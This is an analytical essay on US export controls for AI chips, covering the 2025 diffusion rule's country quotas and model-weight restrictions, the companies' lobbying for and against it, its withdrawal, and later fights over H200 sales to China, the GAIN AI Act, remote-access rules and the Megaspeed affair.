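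Cloud companies from the United States or an allied country could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. Those that received it had to keep at least 75% of their total AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single quota country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An operator had to tell the bureau 180 days before it shipped chips to a new site.

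A national authorisation covered one company in one country and was open to companies from countries subject to quotas. Its ceiling rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The ceiling tripled in the first year, which makes it the nearest official precedent for a growth cap. Chips under this ceiling did not count towards the national quota.

Suppose a quota country's telephone company has licences for 30,000 H100s and a local cloud company has licences for 15,000. A state research centre then applies for 10,000. Only 5,000 remain in the quota, and the bureau's policy is to refuse further licences once it is full. The research centre could still import 1,700 chips a year as small orders, or rent chips from an American cloud company with a data centre in the country. Its government could offer the United States assurances about chip security, which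 might double the quota. The local cloud company could seek a national authorisation and expand under its own ceiling.

The American cloud company might have a limit of its own. If it owns the equivalent of 1 million H100s, with 65,000 in that country, its 7% limit is 70,000, so it can add only about 5,000 of the 20,000 the research centre wants to rent. To host all 85,000, it would need a total fleet of about 1.21 million, so it would first have to install another 194,000 chips elsewhere. A cloud company a tenth of the size would reach its limit in the country at 7,000 chips.

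### Model weights

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. These would have been the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. They applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally refuse to license exports of these weights outside the allied countries, although companies from those countries could store them in secure facilities elsewhere. People abroad could still use the models over the internet.

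The rule exempted published model weights and the weights of any closed model less capable than the best published one. Its restriction on weights would therefore have loosened as published models improved. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

For cloud providers, the control meant asking some customers whether they planned to send model weights abroad. Providers were supposed to ask this when the US subsidiary of a company from a quota country rented chips to train such a model. This would have burdened providers far less than a limit on their chips, and they said little about it in their public objections.

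### The government's reasons

Earlier US export controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of AI chips away from adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security now wanted to control where anyone could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It expected such models to help non-experts develop chemical and biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

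The bureau considered that sending chips or model weights to any country, even an ally, increased the risk that someone would steal them or divert them to an adversary. Chinese companies had reportedly bought restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad. But the bureau also considered that the world would miss much of the benefit of AI if trustworthy foreign companies could not get large numbers of chips, and that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, for which its companies might need large data centres overseas.

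The quotas were also meant to give developers and governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and prepare safeguards, before the means to build them spread. The bureau therefore set the ceilings for national operators about twelve months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

The delay depended on frontier training runs continuing to grow. If one buyer got a country's entire quota of 50,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of full speed, it could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. That is enough to train a model of the size whose weights the bureau wanted to control. A buyer with the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exemption would have needed more than four and a half years. The exemption therefore fits the bureau's purpose better than the quota does, provided that buyers did not combine their chips.

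### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA called the rule "misguided" in a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice-president of government affairs. Finkle argued that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs, do nothing for US security and weaken American companies abroad.

The claim about gaming PCs is only partly right. The rule covered chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and a few of the fastest gaming cards exceed that. But exporters did not need a licence to send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, including gaming cards, to any country outside the embargoed group.

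NVIDIA may also have meant that banks, hospitals and universities now use data-centre chips for ordinary work. That is true, and the bureau could not tell from a chip whether its owner would use it to train a frontier model or detect card fraud. But most such buyers could have used the exemption for small orders or rented chips from an approved cloud company.

Finkle's statement that the rule would do nothing for security does not address the reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries. Microsoft, which also opposed the quotas, thought the rule's security standards would help keep chips from reaching China.

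The argument about competitiveness is stronger, at least over a period longer than the current chip shortage. Customers who cannot get enough NVIDIA chips have a reason to learn a competitor's software, and NVIDIA might not win them back after the quotas end.

### Oracle and the prediction about China

Oracle was the most outspoken cloud company. On 5 January 2025, after seeing details of a draft, its executive vice-president Ken Glueck (2025) predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that people would remember the rule as one of the most damaging ever imposed on American technology companies. He wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese.

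The 80% figure is hard to believe. American buyers, the largest in the world, and buyers from the 18 allies faced no quota. Microsoft was planning to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. Even if every other country had stopped buying American chips, chipmakers would have kept more than half of Microsoft's orders.

More broadly, Glueck predicted that quota countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft made the same argument, comparing AI chips with 5G telecommunications equipment, for which Chinese companies had gained customers around the world a decade earlier. This could happen only if a country wanted more chips than the quota and exemptions allowed, and if China had enough good chips to sell.

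China had few, if any, AI chips to export in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them to companies in China. Even if Huawei had exported all of them and each had performed as well as an Nvidia H100, they would have filled the quotas of only four countries. The comparison with 5G is weak because Huawei could supply telecommunications equipment in volume, which it could not do with AI chips.

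The prediction is more plausible for the 2030s. US restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment slow Chinese production, but may not do so indefinitely. A quota on American chips also gives a Chinese manufacturer customers with few alternatives. Nobody can test the prediction, because the quotas never took effect.

Glueck made a more convincing case about cost. The draft required operators with a universal authorisation to meet FedRAMP High, a standard the US government uses to protect its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. It involves annual outside audits and controls on staffing and access. Thousands of commercial data centres did not meet it and, in his view, had no reason to. Upgrading them all would have been an expensive way to prevent the diversion of chips from a few very large sites.

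Oracle supported some controls. Glueck agreed that the government should restrict the use of chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction or to train frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He suggested that it identify and regulate the few data centres large enough for such training, which use too much power to hide. This would have restricted some of the same clusters as the rule but left most of Oracle's business unaffected.

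### The trade groups

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said the government had rushed out a major change just before a presidential transition and without meaningful advice from industry. It also warned that the rule would cede important markets to competitors. SEMI, whose members make equipment and materials for chip factories, also opposed the rule. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, had asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, not to issue it and described the limits on overseas sales as arbitrary.

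The complaint about consultation is largely fair. The bureau describes a year of discussions with the defence, energy and state departments and the intelligence agencies, but no comparable process with companies. It issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. US law allows this for export controls.

The complaint about haste is weaker. Glueck had expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but the published rule gave them 120, and a year for some of the security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security also invited comments until 15 May. The Federal Register lists 67, a modest number for a rule with worldwide effect. Companies may have expected a new government to affect the rule more than written comments would.

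SEMI's members had reason to object even though the quotas did not cover their products, because their sales depend on growth in chip sales. The members disagreed about the details, but a trade group can object in general terms on their behalf.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft wanted to keep part of the rule. It published its position on 27 February, more than a month after NVIDIA's attack. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the government to remove the quantity limits and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier, but to keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers could use AI. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve applications faster and enforce the rule better.

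Smith's main argument was that customers in quota countries could no longer be sure of getting the capacity they would need later. The bureau had set the quotas only to the end of 2027 and planned to decide on later years as it went along. A data centre takes years to build, and leases can run for 15 years or more. A government or company choosing a cloud provider in 2025 would have had to guess how many chips that provider could install in 2030. Microsoft might therefore have lost contracts long before it reached the quotas.

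The limits would probably not have affected Microsoft much at first. Smith expected a solid majority of its computing power to remain in the United States, and the rule required only half to be there. He did not say how close the company was to the limits of 25% in all quota countries combined and 7% in any one.

Microsoft's proposal also suited its market position. It would have removed the limits on Microsoft's growth abroad but kept security requirements that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Oracle objected to those requirements. Microsoft may have had similar reasons for its earlier support of identity checks on cloud customers, although a security standard that benefits a company can also be worth having.

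In March, when the White House asked for advice on its AI policy, Google wrote that the rule might undermine the new administration's economic goals by placing disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. It did not call for repeal. Unlike NVIDIA, Google had reason to consider the rule as both a buyer and a designer of chips, because its own TPUs would also have counted toward the limits on an operator's fleet.

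### Whether the rule favoured the largest clouds

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued in January 2025 that the rule would benefit the largest American cloud companies, and described it as regulatory capture by Microsoft. The argument rests on the rule's percentage limits. An operator with a universal authorisation could install up to 7% of its fleet in any one quota country, so a larger fleet brought a larger allowance.

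With a fleet equivalent to about 5 million H100s, Google could have put up to 350,000 in any one quota country and 1.25 million across all of them. A company with 400,000 could have put up to 28,000 in one and 100,000 across all of them. The single-country limit would have been especially difficult for a smaller company with one big foreign site. In October 2024, Oracle had announced that it would invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a quota country.

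National authorisations would have reduced this advantage. A local competitor with one could have had 100,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2025. The 7% limit would have kept an American company below that number if it had fewer than 1.43 million H100s in total. Smaller American companies could also have applied for national authorisations, but they would have needed a separate one for each country.

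Microsoft and Google both criticised the rule, which is odd if it favoured them. They may have expected to gain market share from Oracle and foreign competitors but to lose more from slower growth of the whole market. Microsoft's statement supports this explanation, because in it the company describes the AI market abroad as a large opportunity and asks to keep only the parts of the rule that do not limit volume. Glueck reported that some officials defended the rule as a way to protect American hyperscalers from competition. He replied that companies did not "need a ride" and wanted the government out of the way.

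### Anthropic's support

Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, supported the rule. In a statement on 30 April 2025, it asked the government to give the Commerce Department more money for enforcement, reduce the number of chips that countries in the quota group could buy without a licence, and let those with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments.

Anthropic worried that smugglers could split a large purchase into orders just below the limit of 1,700 H100s, which it valued at about $40 million. Ten shell companies could have imported 17,000 H100s a year this way. Exporters would have had to notify the bureau of nearly all of these shipments, but an understaffed bureau might not have noticed that the ten buyers were connected. The additional enforcement money Anthropic requested would have addressed this problem directly.

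NVIDIA replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation, and mocked Anthropic's accounts of chip smuggling as tall tales. The dispute reflects what each company sells. The rule would have reduced the number of customers NVIDIA could sell to freely, and it might have left more chips for American laboratories such as Anthropic and fewer for their foreign competitors. Self-interest may not fully explain Anthropic's position, which is also consistent with its stated view that advanced AI is dangerous.

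Anthropic's support shows that a large buyer of compute can favour a limit that its own suppliers oppose.

### From the draft to the withdrawal

Oracle first wrote about the plan in December 2024. By 5 January, Glueck knew enough about the 200-plus-page draft to describe its exemptions and authorisations one by one. Despite the criticism, the Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January and published it two days later. President Trump took office on 20 January.

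The new administration left the rule in place for almost four months. On 13 May, two days before the rule's requirements would have applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw it, and Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rescission by saying the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the previous administration's policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). He promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

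The department still sought to influence exports to the quota countries after rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that the department issued on the same day. One dealt with chips used to train AI models, and another advised companies on how to prevent diversion. In the third, on advanced Chinese chips, the department warned that using certain Huawei chips could violate US export controls. The government thus responded to the fear that customers would turn to China partly by discouraging them from using Chinese chips.

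The bureau also promised to formally repeal the rule and issue a replacement. But on 7 August 2026, at least part of the rule still appeared in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, a page of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated but unofficial online copy of federal regulations. By then, exporters had relied for well over a year on a decision not to enforce the rule. This protected their sales but gave them less certainty than a repeal, because a later administration could change its enforcement policy more easily than it could write a new rule. Later disputes were mainly about new bills in Congress and sales to China.

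### Lobbying, the new president and foreign governments

The companies got the result they wanted, but the change of president probably mattered more than their lobbying. They had made most of the same arguments to the Biden administration, which kept the quotas anyway. The longer compliance period may have been a concession to them. If so, it was a useful one, because with only 60 days the requirements would have begun in March, before the new administration had decided what to do.

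In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for exports of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China, although this cost the company billions of dollars. Within about a month, however, the administration had sided with NVIDIA on the quota countries. Lobbying seems to have worked where the administration already wanted to promote exports, and to have failed, at least at that time, where officials saw a direct threat from China.

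The companies adapted their arguments to the new administration. NVIDIA twice praised Trump's first administration in a statement issued a week before the inauguration. Microsoft cited a speech by Vice President Vance and warned that the quotas would make it harder to reduce the trade deficit. The Commerce Department later used similar language about innovation and second-tier countries. This is weak evidence that the companies influenced the department, since officials who disliked Biden's regulations could easily have reached the same conclusions on their own.

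Foreign governments also wanted the quotas removed. Smith was in Warsaw with the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, a week before he published Microsoft's statement. He wrote that leaders of countries such as Poland were asking why they were in the second tier. Microsoft had an interest in reporting such complaints, but the Commerce Department's reference to dozens of countries suggests that officials took them seriously.

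The date of the withdrawal supports the same conclusion. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May and then went to the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were subject to quotas under the rule and wanted many more chips. During the trip, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year. The quota would have allowed a tenth as many H100s over three years, and the chips in the agreement would have been faster than H100s. The rule offered other ways to supply some of them, but it would have made such an agreement much harder to carry out.

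The influence of the Emirates is hard to separate from that of NVIDIA, because the Emirates wanted to buy the chips NVIDIA wanted to sell. The companies' clearest influence may have been on whether the administration revised the rule or dropped it. The administration could have kept the security standards, as Microsoft proposed, or kept revised quotas, as Anthropic wanted, but it abandoned the whole rule, as NVIDIA and Oracle had wanted. Apart from Anthropic, hardly any company with much at stake had asked the government to keep the rule.

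## Disputes over chip exports since the rule was withdrawn

After the Trump administration dropped the country quotas in May 2025, the main disputes over chip exports concerned China. NVIDIA won most of them for about a year and a half, getting permission to sell two restricted chips in China and helping defeat the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Its position weakened quickly in November 2026, when the government restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. Compute suppliers did not act together, because some of NVIDIA's largest customers stood to gain from limits on its sales to others.

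### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China, to comply with limits the US government set in 2023. The chip has only about 15% of the H100's processing speed, but its memory is fast, so it is much better suited to inference than to training. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped its sale and led to NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July, after Huang met President Trump, NVIDIA announced that the government would grant licences. NVIDIA also agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which they wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets, so lobbying was probably not the only reason for it.

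The payment gave the US government a financial interest in higher chip sales, while a compute limit would require it to restrict them. But the payment brought in little money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Senate version of the GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana championed, applied to advanced chips bound for about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. A chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to announce the planned sale and let American companies buy the chips instead. It would also have had to certify that no American orders for those chips were waiting, and that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog within 12 months. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*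 (2025) describes these terms.

The certificate about waiting orders could have been the strictest condition. If an American cloud company had ordered 5,000 chips that NVIDIA could not deliver in the usual time, NVIDIA could not honestly have certified a sale of the same chip to China. The bill would have meant some paperwork and delay for NVIDIA when chips were plentiful, but it would have worked almost like a ban in a long shortage.

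Microsoft backed the bill publicly, and Amazon's cloud unit reportedly backed it in private. Anthropic also supported it. Meta and Google did not comment, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

American buyers would have gained access to more chips, possibly at a lower price. Suppose NVIDIA has 100,000 chips to sell. At $30,000 each, American buyers would take 80,000 and Chinese buyers would take the other 20,000. American buyers would take all 100,000 only if the price fell to $27,000. NVIDIA would earn $3 billion by selling to both groups and $2.7 billion by selling only to Americans. Of the $300 million it would lose, $240 million is what American buyers would save on the 80,000 chips they would have bought anyway.

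The large cloud companies also had an interest in an exemption in the Senate text, which would have let trusted American companies that met security and ownership conditions ship chips to their own data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. Microsoft had needed such licences to equip its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The exemption resembled the diffusion rule's approvals for secure operators, which Microsoft had wanted to keep. It would have helped hyperscalers with many foreign sites more than a neocloud that operated only in the United States.

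Microsoft and Amazon use the AI chips they design mainly in their own clouds, so losing Chinese chip buyers would have cost them little. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, which gave it a further reason to support the bill. It had also long argued that exporting chips to China was a security risk.

### The case against the GAIN AI Act

NVIDIA called the GAIN AI Act an unnecessary interference in the market and said the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell accepted the company's claim and argued that the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist. He cited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

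Brookings argued in December 2025 that American companies were shorter of electricity than of chips. It quoted Amazon's chief executive and Microsoft's finance chief, who had both recently said so. Both companies were among the bill's main supporters, so their statements suggest that the exemption and the prospect of lower prices also mattered to them.

Jassy had warned in the same remarks that the chip shortage might come, and it later did. If the bill had become law, NVIDIA could hardly have certified any sales to China during the shortage.

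Howell also objected that the bill would ration chips that the government had already judged weak enough to sell to China, including the H20. He argued that this would protect American buyers but not national security. The objection is fair for older chips, because the bill's test depended on American demand and not on what a chip could do. Supporters could reply that selling any advanced chip to China adds to its computing power, and that selling the chip to an American company would add to America's instead.

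Brookings expected Chinese buyers to negotiate differently if an American company could take the chips at the last moment. They might offer less or turn to another supplier. NVIDIA's competitors could also learn about planned deals from the public notices. The example above suggests that American buyers would gain much of what NVIDIA lost, but the United States would not recover business lost to foreign competitors in the same way.

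The wording would also have caused practical problems. NVIDIA depends on other companies for manufacturing and memory, so a delay at one of them could create a backlog NVIDIA had not foreseen. A regulator could easily decide afterwards that NVIDIA should have expected it. Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, but it opposed a bill that both companies favoured, so their donations don't explain its conclusion.

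The Senate passed its version of the defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, in October 2025. The House version had no equivalent, and negotiators left the act out of the final text in December. According to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, NVIDIA had led the lobbying against the act with White House support.

A year later, Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked him why NVIDIA had fought a bill with that purpose. Huang said he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, though he had described it that way to reporters in 2025.

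### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has six to seven times the processing speed of the H20. The same terms applied to AMD's comparable MI325X.

The Commerce Department put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but now promised to consider each application on its merits. According to JD Supra (2026), the rule covers chips with a TPP (the measure of speed used in the diffusion rule) below 21,000. The H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, is under that limit.

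Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips, and that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The government would collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

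The conditions on supply resemble a mild version of the GAIN AI Act. The administration had helped to defeat that bill but accepted its premise that American buyers should come first. NVIDIA could tolerate the conditions much more easily than the bill, because they gave American companies no right to take over a sale.

The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Many members of Congress disagreed. House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast, a Republican, said at a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if NVIDIA could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

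In November 2026, Mast used a power in the export-control law to publish the licence applications. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the department had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to China's military.

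The approvals came to almost 18 times the quota of 50,000 H100s that the diffusion rule would have set for a country such as Poland. But the records list none of the approved chips as shipped by May. Senator Elizabeth Warren later told a hearing that NVIDIA had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If she meant these licences, she was counting approvals as sales and AMD's chips as NVIDIA's.

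By then, Beijing was holding up deliveries. In August 2026 it approved some H200s for ByteDance and Tencent but required most of each company's US-licensed allowance to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

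NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. The government's 25% share of those sales would have been at most about $600 million. On 17 November, Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason. Congress was investigating NVIDIA at the time, and Beijing's import limits had made the business unreliable. The company could also use scarce components for newer and more expensive chips.

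### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can use NVIDIA chips without owning them by renting capacity in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia, sending its data and code there, and downloading the finished model. From October 2023, US rules barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they did not explicitly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

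The Commerce Department had earlier advised that export rules did not cover cloud computing, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It therefore asked Congress for clearer authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, as passed by the House, would provide that authority by letting the department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

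Oracle opposed the Senate version in June 2026. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) argued that Chinese competitors were at most a product cycle or two behind and that countries were choosing their AI suppliers now. Like Microsoft in 2025, he pointed to Huawei's 5G equipment, which countries had found too expensive to replace. He concluded that American companies had to grow quickly before Chinese ones did. He estimated that the bill would shut American companies out of 30 to 45% of the world market but did not explain the figure.

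Glueck complained more specifically that the bill went far beyond AI. He said it mentioned neither GPUs nor amounts of compute and would prohibit all cloud services to any customer that was Chinese or employed a Chinese national. In his account, it would also stop Oracle from serving a Chinese-owned company in Singapore but not from serving the same company in Shenzhen or Virginia.

If the bill required all this, it would restrict much harmless business, such as a Chinese retailer's website. The House version leaves much to the Commerce Department, which would have to find a serious risk before requiring a licence. Glueck seems to describe the broadest way officials could use the bill. Cloud companies still have some reason to worry, because customers may avoid a service that the government could restrict later.

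Oracle also had money at stake. It has reportedly rented NVIDIA chips to ByteDance on a large scale, and it was investing heavily in Malaysia. NVIDIA sells the chips used in data centres like Oracle's, so the two companies had similar interests in this bill.

### The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres

The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for Congress, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the amount allowed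 without a licence is far too small to train a frontier model.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 10,000 H100s and rents 6,000 of them to Chinese companies. It has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or cut its Chinese business to 750 chips. If it does neither, it risks losing access to American chips. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so the operator could rent out 750 chips at each of several sites only if the sites were separate. Separate sites would be of little use for one large training run, but they might serve a Chinese company that only wanted inference.

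The rule also applies to chips that an operator already owns. A data centre that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks would need permission to rent more than 750 of them to a Chinese laboratory. Suppliers have to ask a data centre about its customers and their owners. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US officials will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to answer. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance can still rent chips to recommend videos.

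Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier or recipient meets reporting requirements. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Oracle may lose Chinese customers in Malaysia, but it can add chips there more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

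The department also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies on a large scale has broken the rules since 2023. Lawyers have questioned this claim because the department's earlier advice seemed to allow such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the interim final rule's statements about past deals "contestable". The interim final rule also finally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

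Like Glueck's suggestion of January 2025, the new rule has a size threshold and leaves most cloud business alone. But its threshold of 750 chips is far below the size of the frontier training sites he had in mind.

Within days, the rule led the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million contract to lease NVIDIA's B300 chips. TSMC and Samsung also halted some shipments to Chinese customers because another part of the rule tightened checks on chips that foundries make for Chinese designers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

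The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the following year by $44 to $62 billion. That would be 6 to 8% of NVIDIA's fiscal 2028 revenue if its revenue grew by 75%. Even if Jefferies is right about the lost Chinese demand, NVIDIA's total revenue doesn't have to fall while other customers are waiting for chips, as Kress had pointed out.

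The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Departments rarely describe their own rules this way, and WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign of disagreement within the administration. NVIDIA had found the Commerce Department receptive to exports, but other officials now had more say.

### Megaspeed and NVIDIA's loss of trust

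Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips. US authorities have investigated allegations that it helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. In June 2025, NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of companies NVIDIA would not sell to. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

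The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The department replied that it had followed proper procedure, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sequence does not prove that NVIDIA influenced the case. On 23 November, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

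Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. NVIDIA's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed its directors to do so.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He denied that NVIDIA had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. When Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, he answered that NVIDIA's investigations had not at that time led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

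Huang's admission hurt NVIDIA's case because the company had dismissed accounts of smuggling in 2025. If NVIDIA had been wrong about diversion, Congress had less reason to trust the company's checks on its customers. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast, after questioning Teter in private, said NVIDIA had probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips. The export analyst Gregory Allen said NVIDIA's compliance executives had told him in 2025 that they had not read news reports on smugglers' methods.

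NVIDIA responded with concessions. Its board set up a committee on national security and export compliance. On 30 November, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US audits. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier said that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible.

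Congress had other reasons besides the scandal to change its position. A House committee had voted overwhelmingly for tighter controls in January, ten months before Huang resigned. Republicans also knew that Democrats would control both chambers from January 2027, which gave them reason to settle the terms first. But in 2025 NVIDIA had been able to rely on the White House and Republican leaders. In November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, and Senate leader John Thune thought new limits very likely, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

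### Three bills in the defence bill

Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into the defence bill.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Suppliers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of chips at the level of NVIDIA's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and remote access by Chinese AI companies | NVIDIA, AMD, and clouds with Chinese customers |
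| Chip Security Act | Exports of advanced chips that have no location tracking or inventory monitoring | Chip designers and their customers abroad |
| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

Mast had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. His original bill treated chips somewhat like weapons. It would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain chips for China, and Congress could have blocked the sale with a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it as a constraint on the president.

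The original procedure would rarely have stopped a sale the president wanted, because he could have vetoed the resolution and Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. The later version is much stronger because it forbids the sales directly. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would have made the ban permanent, so negotiators seem to have shortened it to a minimum of 18 months.

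The ban would cost NVIDIA little at first, since the government already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. But NVIDIA had asked for permission to sell them there, and the bill would prevent those sales even if Trump changed his mind. The ban as Eastland describes it would not cover the H200, because that chip is a generation older than Blackwell.

The Chip Security Act would require spending on software, testing and audits, but it would not reduce the number of chips that lawful customers could buy. Three days before the hearing, NVIDIA weakened the argument that tracking was infeasible by requiring its own software. A tracking system could help NVIDIA sell abroad by giving officials more confidence in its customers.

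The MATCH Act matters most to equipment makers such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The bill would have US officials negotiate with allies first and then apply American controls to foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the final version would require US permission instead. Because these machines need regular maintenance, a complete ban could have gradually reduced output from China's existing factories.

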